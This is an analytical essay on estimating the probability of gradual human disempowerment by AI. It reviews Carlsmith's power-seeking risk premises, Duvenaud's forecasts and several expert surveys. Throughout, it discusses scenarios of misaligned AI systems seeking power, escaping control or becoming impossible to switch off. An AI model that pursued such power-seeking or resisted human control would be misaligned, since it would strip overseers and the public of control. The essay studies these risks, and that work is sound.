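Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a broader criticism of both the paper and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until some event triggers its collapse. Jedlička thinks both are too technologically deterministic, meaning they treat technology as developing largely on its own and society as merely reacting. In both scenarios, feedback only makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

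He expects people to react to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, fear of AI could create political movements long before AI replaced most workers. Some countries would adopt AI faster than others, and trends could reverse. He thinks the future could unfold in more ways than the gradual scenarios allow, so he considers them unlikely to happen as described, though he gives no probability.

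The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss whether the economy, culture and the state could keep one another in check, but mostly to explain how this could fail. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. Remedies can also shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power but come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. These examples show that losses can spread and that remedies can backfire, but not how often either happens, which anyone estimating a probability needs to know.

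Jedlička's argument lowers the probability of a smooth, unopposed decline in human influence, but it could move the total probability of catastrophe in either direction. His "social singularity" is a sudden break in the development of society, caused by people anticipating very advanced AI. Such a break could stop the loss of human influence, or it could lead to a major conflict with dangers of its own.

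### Warnings from aligned AI systems

If AI systems do what people want, they should be able to see gradual disempowerment coming, warn people and help them respond. The first counterargument in the 80,000 Hours profile is that advanced systems may help to solve the problem by default if humanity avoids the other risks from AI. Duvenaud called this possibility the biggest reason for hope.

Duvenaud gave two reasons why it might not be enough. First, people can all see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate. Even attempts to prevent a world war can make it more likely, and companies become more bureaucratic although everyone in them can see it happening. Second, governments may not let citizens have AI systems that are fully on their side. Most people agree that an AI system shouldn't help anyone build a bomb, but a government could also forbid it to help organise a very effective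 protest. The state would then have AI systems that obey it completely, while everyone else would have restricted versions. On the Future of Life Institute podcast *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, he also discussed why aligning AI could become unpopular.

These replies weaken the objection but don't defeat it. The reply about restricted AI systems is strongest if the government has already stopped answering to its citizens, which is part of what the argument is supposed to establish. Good advice also helps with coordination, for example by giving rival countries a forecast they both trust. Duvenaud said it was not at all clear whether better advice or stronger competitive pressure would win in the long run.

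That uncertainty limits the final estimate, because the premises together can't be more probable than the least probable one. If there is a 50% chance that AI advice and better coordination will prevent the loss of control, the probability of gradual disempowerment by this route is at most 50%, even if every other premise is certain.

### Permanence

People have escaped from terrible institutions before. Kulveit and colleagues think this was possible partly because even the worst institutions relied on people and would eventually collapse if they failed to support basic human needs. Automated police and armies would remove that limit. They could also predict and suppress unrest, leaving no way to revolt. Kulveit and colleagues don't treat the outcome as settled, because they believe people can still intervene now.

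In Carlsmith's more hopeful pattern for AI systems that seek power, harmful failures lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and a frightening enough failure could lead to bans that had previously seemed impossible. This depends on people noticing that something has gone wrong. In Duvenaud's scenario, life may be good for a long time, with cheap services and luxury apartments, while the machine economy keeps growing. People would have the least reason to act during this period, even though it is when they would have the most time. The dangerous phase comes when land or energy becomes scarce and people have to compete with machines for it. By then, other members of society may regard it as decadent to spend an acre of land on a few people when it could support millions of digital minds.

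Another counterargument in the 80,000 Hours profile is that people might lose some influence, but this would be unlikely to become an existential catastrophe unless AI systems were actively scheming against them. Someone who finds this convincing could give the first four premises high probabilities and the last one a low probability. The profile describes the likelihood of the various scenarios as very uncertain, and the scenarios themselves as difficult to separate from the risk of AI systems seeking power.

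### Carlsmith's way of getting a number

Carlsmith's report shows how to turn a chain of premises into a probability. He estimated how likely it is that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He assigned each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true, then multiplied the probabilities.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running total |
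|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring it | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
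| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith published the result, about 5%, in April 2021. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

Carlsmith warned readers not to rely on the exact number. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. The result ranged from about 1% with optimistic values for every premise to about 40% with pessimistic ones, though in a forum discussion he put the low end at 0.1%. Rohin Shah reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he put his own numbers into the argument before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he then adjusted to about 4%. Both men used the same premises, which makes their agreement weaker evidence for the estimate.

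Carlsmith's estimate can't serve as a probability of gradual disempowerment. He left out scenarios that don't centre on misaligned AI systems seeking power, including those in which AI empowers the wrong people. That excludes the central case in Kulveit and co-authors' argument, where AI systems do as they are told. But his method still applies. With invented numbers for the five premises listed earlier, the results are:

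| Probability of each premise, given the earlier ones | Probability that all five are true |
|---|---|
| 95% | 77% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 60% | 8% |

Someone who gives each premise a probability of 80% ends up with an overall estimate four times as high as someone who gives each 60%, even though both think every premise is more likely than not.

How the premises are connected can matter even more. Suppose people have a 40% chance of permanently losing influence over the economy, and the same chance for culture and for the state, with each loss independent of the others. If a catastrophe requires all three losses, its probability is 0.4³, or about 6%. If one loss is enough, it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. Assuming that losses spread raises the first figure, which would also reach 78% if losing one system always led to losing the others.

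### Do long chains push estimates down?

A common objection to Carlsmith's method is that breaking an argument into many steps makes its conclusion look less likely than it is, an error sometimes called the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the result, much as in partition dependence. If someone splits an 80% premise about competition into one premise about companies and another about states, each half should average about 89%. If they give both halves 80% out of habit, the total for the gradual argument falls from 33% to 26% only because the premise was split.

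When people estimate the later premises, they may also fail to imagine having learned that the earlier ones were true. Suppose competition is equally likely to be overwhelming or manageable. If it is overwhelming, each of the five premises has a 95% chance of being true, and if it is manageable, 65%. The chance that all five are true is then the average of 0.95⁵ and 0.65⁵, or about 44%. Each premise that comes true makes it more likely that competition is overwhelming, so the probabilities should rise from 80% for the first premise to about 90% for the fifth. A forecaster who leaves them all at 80% gets 33% again and underestimates the risk.

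The conclusion can also be true when some of the premises are false. Carlsmith accepted that this made his calculation a lower bound, and would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that didn't quite fit his premises. The premises of the gradual argument leave out some scenarios too. For instance, people might hand over their influence because AI systems make pleasant companions and good advisers, even where competition is weak.

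One commenter, apparently Rob Bensinger, criticized the method under *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Carlsmith's forum post announcing the report. He thought a 5% risk implied far too much confidence that there would be no disaster. If something is true, he argued, careful study shouldn't leave someone about 94% confident that it is false. Carlsmith answered that this standard was too demanding. If someone has been wrong in 99 of 100 predictions, he said, others should give the next one a low probability, even though it may be right.

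Carlsmith's main reply was that a short argument can have the opposite fault of hiding how many things have to go wrong. He tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak test because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also doubted that the method explained most of the disagreement, and expected people with much higher totals to disagree with him about the premises themselves.

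Another participant in the discussion defended breaking questions down, arguing that good forecasters often do it and that listing the necessary steps corrects for people's tendency to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. A further commenter noted that most events as specific as an AI system disempowering humanity don't happen, so forecasters should ask how likely the argument for such an event is to be right. But this commenter also thought that multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives too low an answer when the steps share a cause, and recommended estimating the probability of that cause directly.

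For gradual disempowerment, the obvious shared cause is the strength of competition, which affects how quickly AI replaces people, whether anyone can hold back and whether the losses can be reversed. The objection about long chains is therefore more serious here than it would be if the premises were unrelated. That is a reason to raise the probabilities of later premises, but it doesn't support high probabilities to begin with.

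### David Duvenaud's 70–80%

In the interview, recorded with Wiblin on 21 August 2025, Duvenaud put the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. He defined doom as a world in which he can see that almost everything he values has been destroyed. People might not be dead in that world, but they might survive only as poor digital copies that nobody ever runs, in a civilisation that no longer aims at anything valuable.

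Wiblin had asked Duvenaud to divide the probability between acute and gradual disempowerment, but Duvenaud gave a single figure for both. The future he considered most likely would also be hard to classify, because he expected gradual disempowerment to continue for a while, perhaps until much of the military was automated, before AI alignment failed or someone took over quickly, for example in a coup. His 70–80% includes such cases, so it doesn't conflict with his uncertainty about whether good AI advice could prevent a purely gradual loss of control. To reach 75% through the five gradual premises alone, he would have to give each of them about 94%.

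He gave such a high number because of competition. Every animal species, he said, has had to die out or evolve into something it would have found alien, and by default people will too. He said something more competitive would replace them, and that it would probably care about growth and nothing important.

Much of Duvenaud's estimate depends on what he values. Wiblin asked how it would change if a dynamic future full of intelligent beings counted as good, even if people today wouldn't find it beautiful. Duvenaud said his probability of doom would then be only 5–10%, mostly from the risk that a stable world power would lock in the wrong values. This change in the definition of doom lowered his estimate by about nine tenths without changing his forecast of events. Carlsmith gave the corresponding premise in his calculation a probability of 95%, and said he hadn't thought about it very much.

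Duvenaud was unsure about the forecast too. He expected competition to prevail because every past empire had failed to lock in its values, and because nobody controls global culture even now. Wiblin thought it more likely that one group would take over completely, or that rival powers would agree to divide the resources of space. Duvenaud called his intuitions on this very weak and said nobody should take his answer very seriously. He also described himself as an amateur in history, economics and sociology, on which much of the argument depends.

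In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an unnamed alignment researcher gave a 25% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that it causes permanent human disempowerment. At least 60 percentage points of the 85% must therefore come from futures in which people are disempowered but not extinct. Like Duvenaud's figure, the 85% doesn't show how much of the disempowerment would be gradual.

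Better estimates would need clearer questions. Duvenaud said that claims such as "humans won't be able to advocate for their own interests" are still very vague. His co-author Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, is working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud is helping to train language models only on text from before a certain year, such as 1930. Researchers can then ask a model to predict newspaper headlines from 1940, see which forecasting methods work and apply them to the future. The researchers want to avoid yes-or-no questions about particular events, because the choice of question can give away the answer. Duvenaud gave the example of a visitor from the future asking whether he was worried about Lithuania invading Canada, which would give him a reason to worry that he hadn't had before.

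## Recent expert panels that rate diffuse harms

Since 2023, researchers have questioned several more groups of experts about AI risk, and some of the questions concern competition, the concentration of power or the loss of human control. In the studies described here, researchers did not ask specifically for the probability of a gradual or multipolar catastrophe. How relevant the answers are to one depends on the event each group had to imagine.

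### Interviews from 2023 and 2024

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean asked whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and, if so, how this would most likely happen, without offering a list of scenarios. Seven respondents accepted the scenario of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly disagreed with it. Some saw the risk as more structural and stressed instability, extreme inequality, gradual disempowerment or a collapse of human institutions. Some experts were therefore worried about gradual disempowerment before Kulveit and co-authors published their paper on it in 2025.

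The interviews don't show how common this view was. McLean counted only the themes that people raised, so the other eight respondents may have agreed with the takeover story, rejected it or talked about something else. Everyone he interviewed already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available.

A list of scenarios can also be hard to use when one answer fits more than one of them. David Krueger, an AI researcher, thought the underlying problem was that humanity is very bad at global coordination. He compared AI to climate change, where decades of scientific consensus have not produced effective joint action. But he expected poor coordination on AI to end with an out-of-control system that roughly fits the conventional picture of a superintelligence. On a questionnaire that listed "competition" and "AI takeover" separately, he could reasonably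 have chosen either.

### A Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. There was one round a month from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Participants needed at least two years of relevant experience or three substantial research contributions. They were more varied than the respondents to the 2021 survey, and included specialists in privacy, discrimination and corporate risk management.

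The 24 risks came from a classification that researchers had built from 74 earlier lists. Experts rated the severity of a risk only if they claimed expertise in it. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to September 2030. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy.

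The experts did this for two situations. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address those risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for five of the risks, with 95% confidence intervals where available.

| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
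|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| AI misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the risks means little. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an estimated probability of at least 10%. With mitigations, all 24 still had at least 5%.

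Two other risks on the list are closer to gradual and multipolar failure. "Loss of human agency" covers people delegating key decisions to AI systems, or AI systems reducing human control. "Multi-agent risks" come from interactions between AI systems, which can lead to conflict, collusion or cascading failures. Neither was among the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations, so the average for each was between 5% and about 10%.

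### What the categories cover

"Competitive dynamics" is partly a structural risk. Saeri and colleagues defined it as an AI race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. But such a race could end with one escaped system taking over the world, or with an accident in a power grid. The 16.6% is therefore the probability of a catastrophe caused by competitive dynamics, regardless of how many AI systems are involved or how quickly it unfolds.

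The drop to 7% is also hard to interpret. Mitigations cut the probability for competitive dynamics by more than half, compared with about two fifths for power centralization. One expert was optimistic because a little coordination might help a lot. For example, AI developers could jointly own an insurance company and use it to police one another. But the main worry about competition is that it stops companies and governments from making such efforts. The mitigation scenario assumes that they make them, so the 7% applies only if part of the problem has already been solved.

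"Power centralization" covers resources and power becoming concentrated among those who control AI. This could happen gradually, but if one company or government ends up in charge, the failure is unipolar. The category also includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which can be very harmful without being an existential catastrophe.

"Loss of human agency" is similarly broad. One expert explicitly mentioned gradual disempowerment and gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, or 5% with mitigations, reasoning that cheap measures seldom address such failures. Another had in mind people who depend on chatbots for emotional support and a possible rise in suicides. Both concerns fit the definition, so even an exact average for this risk would not estimate the probability of gradual disempowerment.

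The experts who discussed many interacting AI systems disagreed about the consequences. One expected a growing number of narrow systems, each pursuing its own goal, to cause many small misalignments. This expert therefore gave less weight to extreme outcomes than someone who expected a single superintelligence that would either be aligned or cause a catastrophe. Another worried less about a sudden takeoff of the first AGI than about many capable systems coordinating faster than people could react.

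### Why the probabilities can't be added or read as shares

The business-as-usual probabilities of the five risks with the highest average severity add up to about 90%. Thirteen others have at least 10% each, so the total for all 24 is at least 220%. The total can exceed 100% because one catastrophe can count under several risks. If competition leads a company to release a system too early, and terrorists use that system to build a biological weapon, the deaths count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks, and perhaps also governance failure.

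Several experts noticed this. One described competitive dynamics as upstream of many other risks, and another called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate one. Saeri and colleagues chose a classification designed to keep the categories separate, but they acknowledge that some overlap in practice.

The experts didn't estimate how the risks are connected, and Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding from the individual figures that at least one catastrophe is likely. Suppose each of 18 risks has exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, if the risks are independent, but 10% if the same event would set off all 18.

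The same difficulty prevents anyone from calculating a share for competition. Consider only competitive dynamics, at 16.6%, and dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%:

| | Chance of a catastrophe from either | Portion involving competition |
|---|---|---|
| Every catastrophe from competition also involves dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 77% |
| The two never occur together | 38.1% | 44% |

Dividing 16.6% by the total for all 24 risks would instead give a share of less than 8%, but that share would mostly reflect how finely the classification divides the other risks. Unlike the 2021 survey, which asked for conditional shares, the Delphi study had its experts rate each risk by itself.

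### What a five-year limit leaves out

The threshold for catastrophic harm is far below an existential catastrophe. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would lose $100 billion if they were out of work for a year, and thought this could happen even in a future that turned out well. Another considered fraud catastrophic once it cost $20 billion a year, apparently because this adds up to $100 billion over five years.

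Like any measure of near-term harm, however, the threshold may miss the early stages of gradual disempowerment. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture catastrophic harm from weapons than from gradual social and economic change, which could affect their ratings. They also note that they rank permanent authoritarian rule level with 1 million deaths on their scale, though it might belong nearer to 100 million.

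One participant was most concerned about the loss of human agency because the best opportunities to prevent the worst outcomes might all come within the next five years. In this expert's scenario, people depend so heavily on millions of autonomous AI agents that they can't turn the agents off to find out what has gone wrong. The decisions that make this unavoidable could be made by 2030 even if the harm comes later, but a rating of harm by 2030 would not count them.

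Answers to a separate question are weak evidence that the severity ratings miss some slow harms. All the experts could choose up to three risks that concerned them most, whether or not they claimed expertise in them. Excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but twentieth by severity. One expert described it as a silent, self-reinforcing loss of human judgement that is extremely difficult to reverse. But the two rankings come from different groups of people, and Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside someone's own field may stand out more.

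The experts' reasons tell us more about structural risk than their percentages do. Many thought that the advantages of large AI companies would reinforce themselves, making the concentration of power hard to reverse. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study for general readers, lists competition, the replacement of human labour and market concentration as possible reasons why so much risk would remain after mitigation. It suggests that competition policy and worker protections may also be necessary, because safeguards built into AI models may not solve such problems.

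### Forecasts that count deaths

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions). The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The most severe AI event in the survey was a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people at today's population, within five years.

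The median expert gave the following probabilities for an AI-related catastrophe of this size:

| Pace of AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These probabilities are conditional on the pace of progress, not on a catastrophe occurring. To get an unconditional probability, a forecaster also needs the probability of each pace. For example, if there were a 30% chance of rapid progress and a 70% chance of slow progress, the probability by 2100 would be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%.

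Because the question sets a threshold in deaths, it excludes every future in which people lose their influence but stay alive, such as one where AI systems govern the world and provide for everyone. An economist who expects comfortable but permanent powerlessness could therefore give the same answer as one who expects a golden age. For Christiano this would be a large omission, because most people are still alive after ten years in more than half of his bad futures.

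Some lethal but gradual failures would also fall below the threshold. If hardship caused by AI killed an additional 1% of the population each year, it would kill about 40% over 50 years but only about 5% in any five-year period, short of the 10% needed to count. The forecasters also had to judge whether AI had directly caused the deaths. If people starved because machines had become a more profitable use of farmland, as in the story by Critch and Tsimerman, forecasters might disagree about whether AI was the direct cause.

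The question of what counts as AI-related also affected a second result. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause and calculated AI's share of the risk for each respondent. The median share among experts was about 67% if AI progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Experts with high shares argued that AI was becoming so entangled with every possible catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without AI. Others considered dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics substantial in their own right. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how to classify a war or pandemic in which AI plays some role.

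The experts and superforecasters also considered much smaller events, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster at 70%, compared with 35% among the public. If one happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a one in four chance that it will happen by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives about a 15% chance of such an event by 2031, but this is only a rough estimate because products of medians can be misleading.

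The Delphi experts gave a higher probability, 21.5%, to catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone by September 2030, even though their death threshold was 20,000 times as high. Differences between the respondents probably explain some of this gap, and averages are more sensitive than medians to a few very high answers. The forecasters were also looking for a distinct harm event, whereas the Delphi experts could include intangible damage and losses that build up over years. Whether accumulated harm counts, and how, matters a great deal when estimating the probability of gradual failure, which may never produce a distinct event.

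### Democratic backsliding and government restrictions

The forecasts about democracy come closer to measuring a loss of influence without mass deaths. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. The median expert expects this number to stay about the same until 2040. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports that if AI progress is rapid, there is a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will become authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance that at least three will.

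These forecasts are relevant to the claim that states will serve their citizens less well once they depend on them less. The forecasters who expected more backsliding pointed to better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. Such tools could help a government rule without its citizens' cooperation, but human rulers would still be in control. A country could also keep free elections and a good score on the index while voters and politicians leave nearly every important decision to AI systems. Countries can become democratic again, so even a correct forecast for 2040 would not show that a loss of influence was permanent.

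Another forecast bears on whether competition makes restraint impossible. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey ended, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count towards the forecast because the company had already released both models.

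Such restrictions, like the world's restraint on human cloning, are only weak evidence that people would give up cheap machine labour, since delaying one dangerous model means giving up far less.

### What AI safety leaders expected in February 2026

The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk, surveyed attendees beforehand and published the answers of the 59 respondents who agreed to this. The respondents' median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

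This panel's question covers gradual failure better than those of the other panels described here. It includes non-lethal outcomes, and its horizon is long enough for a slow process to finish. The median respondent gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2033, which would leave 67 years for people to lose their influence. But the question didn't cover how the loss would happen or require that AI cause it. One respondent's estimate came mainly from the effects of technological progress more generally, such as a nuclear war following the collapse of civilisation.

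Respondents also disagreed about what "disempowerment" meant. One excluded futures in which human preferences, after reflection, still have a major influence, even if today's kind of human no longer exists. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not be bad. A third thought that handing over control would probably also lead to extinction. Two people could therefore both answer 25% even if one expected most people to die and the other expected most to survive without power.

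The 15-point difference between this 25% and the 10% for a deadly AI catastrophe under rapid progress is not an estimate of the risk of non-lethal disempowerment. The two medians come from different people, only the 10% median is conditional on rapid progress, and a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity need not end in extinction or disempowerment.

The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into particular problems. Answers could range from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

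| Problem | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People using AI to take over, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state | +0.78 |
| Making the future better, beyond avoiding catastrophe | +0.51 |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | −0.14 |

Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more effort on takeovers by people. The slight preference for less work on misaligned AI came almost entirely from those who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more. When asked to choose up to three fields that most needed significant additional resources, respondents most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the US. Only 15% chose technical safety research.

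These answers don't mean that respondents thought misaligned AI was unlikely to take over. Someone may consider a problem the most dangerous and still want additional money to go elsewhere because many people already work on it. One respondent said their answers mainly reflected which problems seemed most neglected. The preferences do suggest that many leaders no longer think aligning AI systems is enough, a view that also underlies most arguments about gradual disempowerment. But a dictator using obedient AI to seize power is a different problem from people slowly becoming unnecessary to the economy.

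One critic, whom another commenter grouped with researchers on multi-agent and sociopolitical safety, thought the survey mostly amplified views that were already prominent. According to the critic, the organisers invited people partly because they shared an outlook, then gave them essays by influential members of that group recommending more work on AI-enabled takeovers by people. The organisers then polled the attendees and presented the results as a consensus among leaders in the field. The critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk.

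The critic also found the question about resources confusing. If the total budget is fixed, more for one problem means less for another, so at least one must get a negative score. If the budget can grow, a respondent could ask for more of everything. If some respondents assumed a fixed budget and others a growing one, the average for misaligned AI could easily be slightly negative.

An organiser replied that the effect was real but smaller than the critic suggested. Soon after the essays went online, attendees' votes determined which ones were most prominent, and many people had probably completed the survey before reading them. This reasonably answers the complaint about the reading list, but it doesn't address who was invited. One attendee thought only about two and a half of five major groups in the field were decently represented. Another commenter was more concerned that such a large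 meeting mixed the few people who shape the field's ideas with many who don't.

### The panels side by side

| Panel | Event | Horizon | Respondents | Can gradual failure be isolated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McLean | Existential catastrophe, with causes in respondents' own words | None | 17 AI safety experts | As a theme, but without a probability |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | 2025–2030 | 272 experts, with 34 to 163 claiming expertise in each risk | No, because the risks overlap and mix sudden with gradual harm |
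| Forecasting Research Institute, catastrophe | AI-related deaths of more than 10% of people within five years | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | AI experts and superforecasters | No, and non-lethal failures don't count |
| Forecasting Research Institute, democracy | Number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies | 2040 | AI experts and superforecasters | Only one possible symptom |
| Summit attendees | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 59 people working on existential risk | No, though the total includes it |

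## How reliable such probabilities are

Two panels may give different probabilities because they considered different events, so a gap between them doesn't show that either is wrong. Errors are easier to spot when similar people answer nearly the same question. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016, and it gives random groups of them differently worded questions.

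### The same question in different words

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Most saw one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Nearly all of them also divided 100% probability among possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad, of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such AI will exist at some point.

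| Event | Median | Mean | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |
| High-level machine intelligence has extremely bad effects, such as extinction | 5% | 9.0% | 2,704 |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than a catastrophe from AI advances in general. Respondents nevertheless gave it a higher probability, and the 2022 survey found the same pattern, with medians of 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general. Naming a cause may make a catastrophe easier to imagine. The last row covers a broader range of bad outcomes and assumes very capable AI, which should raise the probability, yet its mean is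 the lowest. Respondents also had to assign probability to good outcomes, which may have lowered their answers.

The medians make these differences look larger than they are. Across the first three questions, the share of respondents who answered 10% or more ranged from 41% to 51%. Because respondents favor round numbers, a ten-point shift in that share is enough to double the median.

This matters for the fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the Czech technology site SMARTmania reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18% for extinction or severe disempowerment, from 1,489 answers. Compared with the first row of the table, the median doubled but the mean rose by less than two points, so saying that researchers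 had become twice as worried would be misleading. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25% and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

Wording had a far larger effect in research for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting competition with a report published in 2023. One group of college graduates saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of graduates who answered in the ordinary way.

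In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace doubts that AI researchers who write 5% mean something like one in a million. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would probably choose 0% or 1%. She also knows of only one study that found such an extreme effect, and researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. These are good reasons to prefer 5% to one in a million, but they don't help in choosing between 5% and 2%.

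Individual estimates in the news differ even more in what they refer to. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three from AI researchers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave extinction a chance of more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no stated time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because his estimate depends on that assumption, Williams could still think extinction at any time is less likely than Irving does.

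AI Impacts also had 1,345 of its 2023 respondents rate how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The highest proportions choosing "substantial" or "extreme" were:

- false information, such as deepfakes: 86%
- manipulation of public opinion: 79%
- dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses: 73%
- authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations: 73%
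- worsening economic inequality: 71%

Every scenario on the list got one of those two ratings from more than 30% of respondents. Respondents may have rated a scenario highly because they found it likely, disastrous, or both, so the ratings don't measure each scenario's share of the total risk. Authoritarian control and inequality could both contribute to a gradual failure, but a respondent could find them extremely concerning without expecting either to become permanent.

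### Who answers

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't respond to her invitation. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she suggests that such surveys attract people who have less email to answer or are keener to be heard, and so attract more junior researchers. She also criticises the survey's choice of conferences, which left out the main ones on AI and ethics.

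Grace replies in the *FAQ* that people worried about extinction did not produce the 5% median. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This evidence is fairly convincing for the median but less so for the mean, which a few very high answers can raise considerably.

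In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) used a much smaller survey to look for the causes of disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses. About two thirds of respondents were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that Field also took part in.

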